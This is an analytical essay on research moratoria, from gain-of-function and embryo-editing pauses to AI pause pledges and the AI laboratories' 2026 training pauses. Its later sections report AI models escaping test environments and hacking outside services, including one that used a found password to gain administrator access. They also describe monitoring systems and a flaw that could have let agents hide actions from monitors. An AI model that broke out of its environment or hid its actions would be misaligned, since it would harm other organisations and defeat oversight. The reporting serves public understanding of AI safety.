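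The pause changed the funding rules but not what the researchers wanted to do. That August, after a different bird flu called H7N9 had begun infecting people in China, Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on it. The government responded by extending its special review to H7N9. Without such a review, the field would have returned to where it was in 2011 once the pause ended.

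### The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next halt came after workers at American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in the summer of 2014, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The halt applied to influenza and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

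NIH identified 21 of its projects as covered by the pause and later exempted 10 of them, including work on laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments. The other 11 stayed paused until 19 December 2017, more than three years after the announcement.

The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Meanwhile, officials commissioned a large study of the risks and benefits and consulted the same advisory board. Under the framework that followed, a federal committee had to review any proposal likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen before the health department could fund it. Only a handful of projects reached the committee in its first years. It approved flu projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose laboratories were at the centre of the first dispute. Both could resume work with the same aims after two pauses, but they now needed permission.

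Whether a study could continue depended on how the pause defined risky research. In 2016 NIH accepted that a grantee's experiments on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the funding pause, because nobody expected the resulting viruses to be more dangerous to people. Critics later fiercely disputed that judgment. One weakness of the pause, whoever was right, was that researchers had to predict a study's outcome to know whether the pause applied to it.

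A funding pause also can't stop researchers who don't need the funder's money. Cook-Deegan describes how, when the American government declined for years to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics and officials lost their most direct way of influencing it. Pathogen research is harder to move, because it needs expensive laboratories and has few commercial customers, but other governments can pay for it.

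The United States then replaced its rules again. A broader oversight policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump displaced it with a new halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, to last until his officials had written a stricter policy. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and threatened violators with up to five years without federal grants. In July NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials had 120 days to finish the new policy but missed the September deadline.

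### Heritable genome editing

Changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm affects every later generation as well as the child. Governments restricted such changes long before anyone could make them reliably. Cook-Deegan compares three approaches from the 1990s. Germany made the changes a crime. Britain required a licence for embryo research and ruled out licences for genetic changes. The American committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals, so it could reverse its position without a new law. Cook-Deegan preferred the American approach because a strict ban can block treatments its drafters had not foreseen. His example was replacing the faulty mitochondria (the energy-producing parts of a cell) that some mothers pass to their children. Britain amended its law to allow that treatment in 2015.

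By then the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made deliberate changes much easier. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, urged scientists not to attempt heritable editing in patients for the time being. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. They said laboratory research could continue, but they named nobody to decide when either condition had been met.

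In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none had stopped him. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, but only after the fact. In 1974 the hope of being first had favoured restraint, but in this case it favoured going ahead. Publication would still expose the experiment, but He seems to have expected the exposure to bring him fame.

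The Chinese state punished He Jiankui after his colleagues had failed to restrain him. China's guidelines already forbade what he had done but carried no real penalties, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and an amendment that took effect in 2021 made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

In response to the births, 18 scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, proposed in March 2019 that countries pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide to permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Other prominent scientists preferred to set detailed standards without using the word "moratorium", and no global agreement followed.

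National laws did most of what the proposed moratorium would have done. A 2020 survey found that of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Five of the 75 had possible exceptions. There was also less incentive to race than in the insulin case. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few would have needed a clinic that offered editing.

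Investors now seem to expect a larger market. In May 2025 three international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, and within months companies were raising money to work on embryo editing. Preventive, which announced about $30 million in funding that October, says it will study whether the technique can be made safe before trying to use it. Manhattan Genomics also wants to prevent inherited disease. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. If companies moved there, the race could continue beyond the reach of national bans, much as Cline took his experiment abroad.

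The main American barrier is itself temporary. Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a deliberately edited embryo. The ban expires with each budget, and Congress has kept renewing it. Renewal has been easy while hardly anyone stood to profit from a lapse, but the new companies will have a reason to lobby against it.

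## What became of the AI halts called for, promised or imposed before mid-2026?

In 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked a small field with little money at stake to stop two kinds of experiment, and it did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, asked the much richer AI industry for a similar pause.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify. If developers didn't agree to one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a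 Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Roussel and colleagues. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but contained no call for them to stop any work.

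Six months after the letter, MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported that the pause "didn't happen, obviously". The main developers spent the time as follows:

| Developer | What it did between April and September 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time; added features to GPT-4 |
| Google | Merged its two AI laboratories; announced in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4 |
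| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 in July |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 in July, for anyone to download |
| xAI | Musk announced this new company in July, less than four months after signing the letter |

OpenAI seems to have complied with the open letter for at least part of the six months without changing its plans. A mutual pause would therefore have delayed less training than the size of the controversy suggested. Google is the most likely to have breached the letter's terms, since it released Gemini in December and claimed that the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most tests.

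Critics mostly raised the overhang objection, but the letter's threshold would also have given an inspector no agreed number to check. Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute. The institute's FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different limit, because a smaller model trained with better methods can be more powerful.

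The threshold would also have affected competitors very unequally. OpenAI was ahead and would have had to stop completely, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. A six-month pause would probably have produced a closer race, with several companies at GPT-4's level by the end.

Supporters nevertheless consider the letter useful. That September, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had achieved more than he expected, citing US Senate hearings and a British summit on AI safety. He also said that many executives privately wanted a pause but felt that no company could stop alone. If they were sincere, they were in a trust dilemma, but they may not have been, since an executive loses nothing by saying this to a campaigner.

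Roussel and colleagues expect growing concern about AI to make a moratorium more likely. As evidence of that concern, they cite the letter, the later statement and opinion polls, including one in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause. The letter helped make the danger a mainstream topic, though companies raced harder in the meantime. The release of GPT-4 a week before the letter had a similar effect on public attention, and the polls can't separate the two effects.

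### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, imposed a halt within days of the letter, but for different reasons. On 20 March 2023, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages.

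The sudden block gave economists a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the block, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries. Their main measure was whether a user had published a release, a packaged version of a program that others can install.

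Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians who listed no organisation showed no such drop, and the total activity of both groups barely changed.

The 50% figure describes a small number of releases. The sample included about 960 Italians with an organisation, and a typical user published a release on 2.4% of days. The estimated fall therefore amounts to about 12 fewer people publishing a release on each of the two days.

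Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this study with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output more broadly. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible explanation is that they had been wasting time on faulty code from ChatGPT, but the data don't show who had been using ChatGPT.

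Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. They fell over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of a harder-to-detect version of the Tor anonymity network rose by roughly a tenth that week. The two economists had no daily figures for VPN use, so the number of people who evaded the block is unknown. Programmers could also legally keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

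The block ended on 28 April, when OpenAI met most of the conditions that Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) had set out 16 days earlier. OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data for training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, it also let people have inaccurate information about them erased, and gave all Europeans a form to keep their conversations out of its training data.

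None of the changes required OpenAI to retrain a model or delay the next one. The authority told OpenAI to name a different legal basis for training, but put off deciding whether that basis was valid. It lost its best means of pressure when it let OpenAI restore ChatGPT in Italy before the company had run a public information campaign, which was due by 15 May. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because, in its view, the company had never run the campaign as ordered.

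On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine against OpenAI, because Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for the company in February 2024, after recognising its Irish subsidiary as its European base. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, so the main legal question behind the block was still unsettled after three years.

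### Face recognition for the police

The companies that stopped supplying face recognition to American police in June 2020 acted under public pressure, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition to anyone. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021), Microsoft then said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Critics of Rekognition cited research in which it had trouble identifying the sex of people with darker skin, a finding Amazon disputed.

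In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to act and that a year might be enough time to write appropriate rules. Organisations looking for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service. In May 2021, with no law in place, Amazon extended the halt "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Sun Journal (2021) reported that the halt applied worldwide and that Amazon would not elaborate on its decision. Congress has still not passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for.

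The three companies gave up little police business for others to take over. Microsoft said in 2020 that it wasn't selling face recognition to American police departments. Amazon's best-known police customers were a sheriff's office in Oregon and the city of Orlando, which had already ended its trial. Most police forces bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, none of which joined the pause. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, kept growing. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had used it for nearly a million searches. Amazon had so few police customers that little of that growth can have come from them.

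Amazon's halt was also narrower than it sounded. Its terms of service later described a moratorium on police comparing faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. Amazon said the project didn't break the moratorium.

American police still use face recognition in 2026, under varying state and local rules. California's three-year ban on the technology in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. Virginia and New Orleans each adopted strict limits and loosened them within two years. Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, decided in 2019 not to add face matching to them, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that have it. Immigration officers in the United States now scan people's faces in the street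 with a phone app.

Amazon's pause has probably lasted because police contracts were a tiny part of its business, and ending the halt would bring bad publicity for a small reward. The police were a main market for the specialists, which never stopped selling to them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have ended. The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels, loosely modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic described each level to the British AI summit that autumn as an if-then rule. If a model had certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place.

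In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people had read more into this sentence than it said. Anthropic had promised only to wait for the safeguards it had itself specified, which might still leave considerable risk. It had not yet written the requirements for the fourth level and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems, so nobody knew what keeping the promise would require.

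The policy always had an exception for competition, and the exception grew:

| Version | When Anthropic might not keep to the original safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| October 2024 | If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If Anthropic had no significant lead over its competitors |

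The promise came closest to being tested in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the third level of safeguards for the first time. Eight days earlier, it had revised the policy and narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect the model from. Critics thought the company was weakening its requirements just before it had to meet them. But Anthropic had new protections against misuse and theft ready on the day of release, and the threat of having to wait had presumably encouraged it to build them. A conditional promise can improve safety in this way without causing a pause.

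On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, matching the number of versions it had issued in the first two and a half years.

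The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. On this view, if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models.

This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when the open letter described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories.

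A promise to stop is only useful if it holds when competition makes stopping difficult. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, raised a different worry with Time. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

An invented example shows why a company might promise to halt and later break its promise. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the condition for stopping will ever be met, and stopping would cost it $10 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $2 billion, so it is worth making if it attracts $3 billion worth of staff, customers and goodwill. If the condition is met, the company has already had most of those benefits and keeping its word now costs the full $10 billion, so it will stop only if breaking the promise would cost more.

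The promise costs even less for a company that expects to back out. If rewriting the policy would cost it $1 billion in lost trust, the expected cost of the promise is only $0.2 billion. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the promise alone whether a company intends to keep it, and a sincere company can change its mind as its rivals catch up. Anthropic also wrote the condition, judged whether it had been met and could amend it, so others could raise the cost of backing out only by criticising the company.

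The 2026 version is more believable, because a company with a large lead can wait without falling behind. But if every developer adopted the same rule, it could bind only one of them at a time, and none when the leaders were close together.

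## What did the AI laboratories' pauses of 2026 change?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That summer it paused part of its work anyway, as did OpenAI, after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of Anthropic's models reached live outside systems because an error had left a test environment connected to the internet. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, used a stored password it found to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

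Several of the pauses covered reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The model often practises with real tools, such as a computer where it can run code, so it has opportunities to escape.

| Laboratory and date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
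| OpenAI, July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Research use without those abilities | The Hugging Face attack | Restarted job by job; many jobs still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Two weeks |
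| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Need for more evidence that models behave as intended | Restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier RL environments | Other training and evaluation | Models had reached outside systems | Several weeks |
| Meta, disclosed in September | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Unclear |
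| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days; restarted 1 October |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some newer models | Other releases | Filters against misuse not yet good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, existing products | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks; restart planned for January 2027 |

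OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the main source for the July and August pauses, and the company's later post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date of the largest run. OpenAI is also the source for the 11-day pause in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned his company's delay in September. No safety pause of training at Google, xAI or DeepSeek is publicly known.

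All of these pauses were unilateral, and none stopped all of a company's AI development. For instance, Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's delay does not affect the availability of its current models.

### How the laboratories used the time

In August OpenAI rebuilt the defences around its research. It required stronger sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) for any code written by a model, and it expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two-week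 pause therefore led to a procedure for much shorter pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main security document.

These changes did not prevent another escape. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest RL run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The controls may have been unfinished rather than badly designed, since in August OpenAI had only begun to introduce them and many research jobs had yet to move to the new environments. Either way, the company had resumed its largest run before it could reliably keep its models offline.

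During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to reach the live internet and to send messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company fixed the flaws they found and moved training and evaluation to offline environments.

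Some of this work helped people outside the company. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger.

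It's less clear whether 11 days were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

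Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model.

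The staff transfers may matter more than the six-week pause itself. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe far more if the leader spends it on safety research than on serving customers. Moving researchers also limits the rebound, because fewer people are left to improve the next model during the pause. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the 100 transferred staff are only around 2% of the company, but they include some of its senior technical leaders. If they return to their old teams in January, the effect on both safety and speed could be small.

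### Rivals carried on

Other laboratories kept releasing models during the pauses. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, before OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed. It began releasing Gemini 4 models in mid-October, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next pretraining run.

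OpenAI and Anthropic both paused during the summer, but each was reacting to break-ins by its own models, and neither seems to have been matching the other. Similar accidents can make rivals stop at about the same time without giving either reason to expect restraint from the other later.

The companies also made it hard for rivals to respond by disclosing so much so late. When OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause on 18 August, it described the pause in the past tense. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a competitor relying on its public statements could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. In a trust dilemma, a pause changes rivals' expectations only if they can see it, ideally early enough to join.

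Anthropic's pretraining delay gave rivals more notice, since it had at least a month to run when Amodei announced it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that no incident had prompted it. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay supporting limits on superintelligence, but they did not announce a matching delay. In it, they complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. The pauses had evidently not answered that question, even between two companies that had both just paused.

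### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI's essay of 30 November claimed that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. In August the company had mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has an interest in saying this, because a pause that set it back looks more responsible and strengthens its case for rules that also bind its competitors.

The best evidence that the new safeguards slow work is OpenAI's August estimate that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though this varies a lot between jobs. If OpenAI can't add chips for these jobs, 20 of every 120 units of computing power go to monitoring, and the same chips do about a sixth less ordinary work. After 84 days, that loss equals 14 days of work, as much as a two-week stop would lose. The lasting safeguards could therefore slow OpenAI more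 than the pause that introduced them, although this comparison covers only monitored work.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. But in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, so the company might have held it back even if training had never stopped.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI on a benchmark index while OpenAI was paused, but the pause probably did not cause this. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on an index of model ability published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Frontier models take longer than two days to train, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 before the pause began, and would probably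 have released it on the same day without one. The same applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced before OpenAI's pause was over.

The effect of a pretraining delay takes much longer to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes six months from the start of pretraining to release. A model that Anthropic started in mid-November 2026 would appear in mid-May 2027, and a six-week delay would move it to the end of June. Customers would notice the delay only during those six weeks in 2027, so it can't have caused a rival's success in October 2026. An RL pause should have a quicker effect because RL happens closer to release, but the RL pauses were also shorter.

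Sales figures don't isolate the cost of pausing either. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by only 45% in the third, when it had paused some of its RL training. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz links the weak quarter to other factors: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable models had problems with data retention, and Astra was impressive. OpenAI also paused during the third quarter and, by his account, did better than Anthropic.

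Vercel, a platform for software developers, reports that open models, which anyone can download, rose from 13% of its text traffic in April to more than half in August. Most of that rise came before the laboratories' pauses could have affected it, and open models are often much cheaper. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

A late model could nevertheless be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to replace its products quickly to maintain sales. In October Amodei wrote on X that holding back Mythos, a powerful model, from February to June 2026 had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches. This claim is more specific than OpenAI's, but it is still the company's own estimate. It also concerns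 a delayed release, and Anthropic could keep learning from Mythos while customers waited, which it can't do with a model it hasn't trained.

Amodei considers the six-week pretraining delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. That loss would be mostly commercial if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay will barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive.

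### Were the pauses real?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the pretraining delay happened, because no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The blog makes the same objection to Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models. Safety research is exempt, and the blog finds no sign that anyone outside the company checks what counts as safety research.

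The blog also cites the timing as grounds for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. The company had already released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Tech Trenches concludes that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule.

The autumn's product releases don't show whether the delay was real, because a training run due to start in November could not have produced a model for sale on 9 November. They do show how little customers and investors had to give up at the time. A better test will be whether Anthropic's next generation of models appears later than its usual pace suggests, though outsiders will find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary technical problem.

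Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, provides a partial check. In the version published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement there can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something.

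The document doesn't specify which delay it refers to. Tech Trenches assumes it was the one Amodei announced five weeks later. The Reuters report carried by NDTV describes a pause of more than a month and does not connect it to a November start. If it was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before listing its shares, and the essay mainly added a minimum length and a second reason, the quality of the model's alignment. If not, Anthropic delayed pretraining twice. A single delay seems more likely, because a company filing in late October could plausibly describe a recent decision to postpone a run planned for November.

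The filing also makes it harder to dismiss the delay as publicity for the share sale. Anthropic mentioned the delay among about 94 pages of risks, when it could have advertised its caution to investors more prominently. It also warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but this doesn't show that it lost any revenue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies commonly list a very wide range of risks before going public.

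Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, but that may not mean investors saw no cost in the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. If the S-1 described the same delay, investors had also already had five weeks to take it into account.

The outside evidence for OpenAI's September pause is slightly better. The Brotli flaw has a public record and the software's developers released a fix, so people outside OpenAI can confirm that its security work found at least one real problem, though not that training stopped for 11 days. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's systems for their pilot review, but their published findings concern the company's vulnerabilities.

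### What spread between the companies

Support for slowing down spread further than the pauses did. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that by 30 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei and several chief scientists, had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In the text quoted by the AI Futures Project, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but signing did not commit them to stop work.

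Critics called the letter naive about China and suspected the signatories of wanting rules that would protect established companies. They also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. But employees can sincerely want everyone to stop and still expect their own employer to continue, since it would lose ground by stopping alone. The pauses that followed weaken this defence a little, because they showed that a company could stop some of its most important training for a week or two without an obvious disaster for its business.

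Companies have also begun to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators by November. METR had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast its models were improving. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public still depends partly on what the company chooses to release.

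On 29 September, two days before OpenAI restarted training, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei sees it as support for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The companies made the same promises about oversight, but the accord did not require any of them to match OpenAI's pause or prevent them from taking advantage of that pause.

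Oversight probably spread more easily than pausing because a company risks much less by adopting it alone. Letting in evaluators takes some staff time and may produce embarrassing findings, but a laboratory that stops training may lose its lead to rivals that carry on. So rivals have a reason to keep training when one laboratory pauses, but they also have a reason to let in evaluators when it does, especially if this impresses customers or the government.

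Amodei's theory of how good practices spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top", fits this pattern. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. That could work for pauses too, if enough researchers preferred to work for a company that was willing to stop. But a pause also delays the advanced models that many of them want to build, so it could help or hurt recruitment.

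### The reasons to race

In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He presents Anthropic's delay as a way to develop more carefully while continuing to compete. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would stop if it came close to losing its position.

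Anthropic's S-1 gives investors a similar picture. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company is willing to accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but thinks the rest of its programme for pacing AI has to apply across the industry. Its business plan depends on AI doing more of the work of building better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Yeni Şafak reports that the company also warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser safety rules. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted by CBS News, described the company as asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

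Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure. Since late 2025 it has promised to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and it owes this money even if its business does badly. A pause in training doesn't reduce these bills, though the company can still use the chips for safety research or to serve customers. It has more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could easily afford a six-week delay. A longer one would be harder to justify to shareholders if its rivals were releasing better models.

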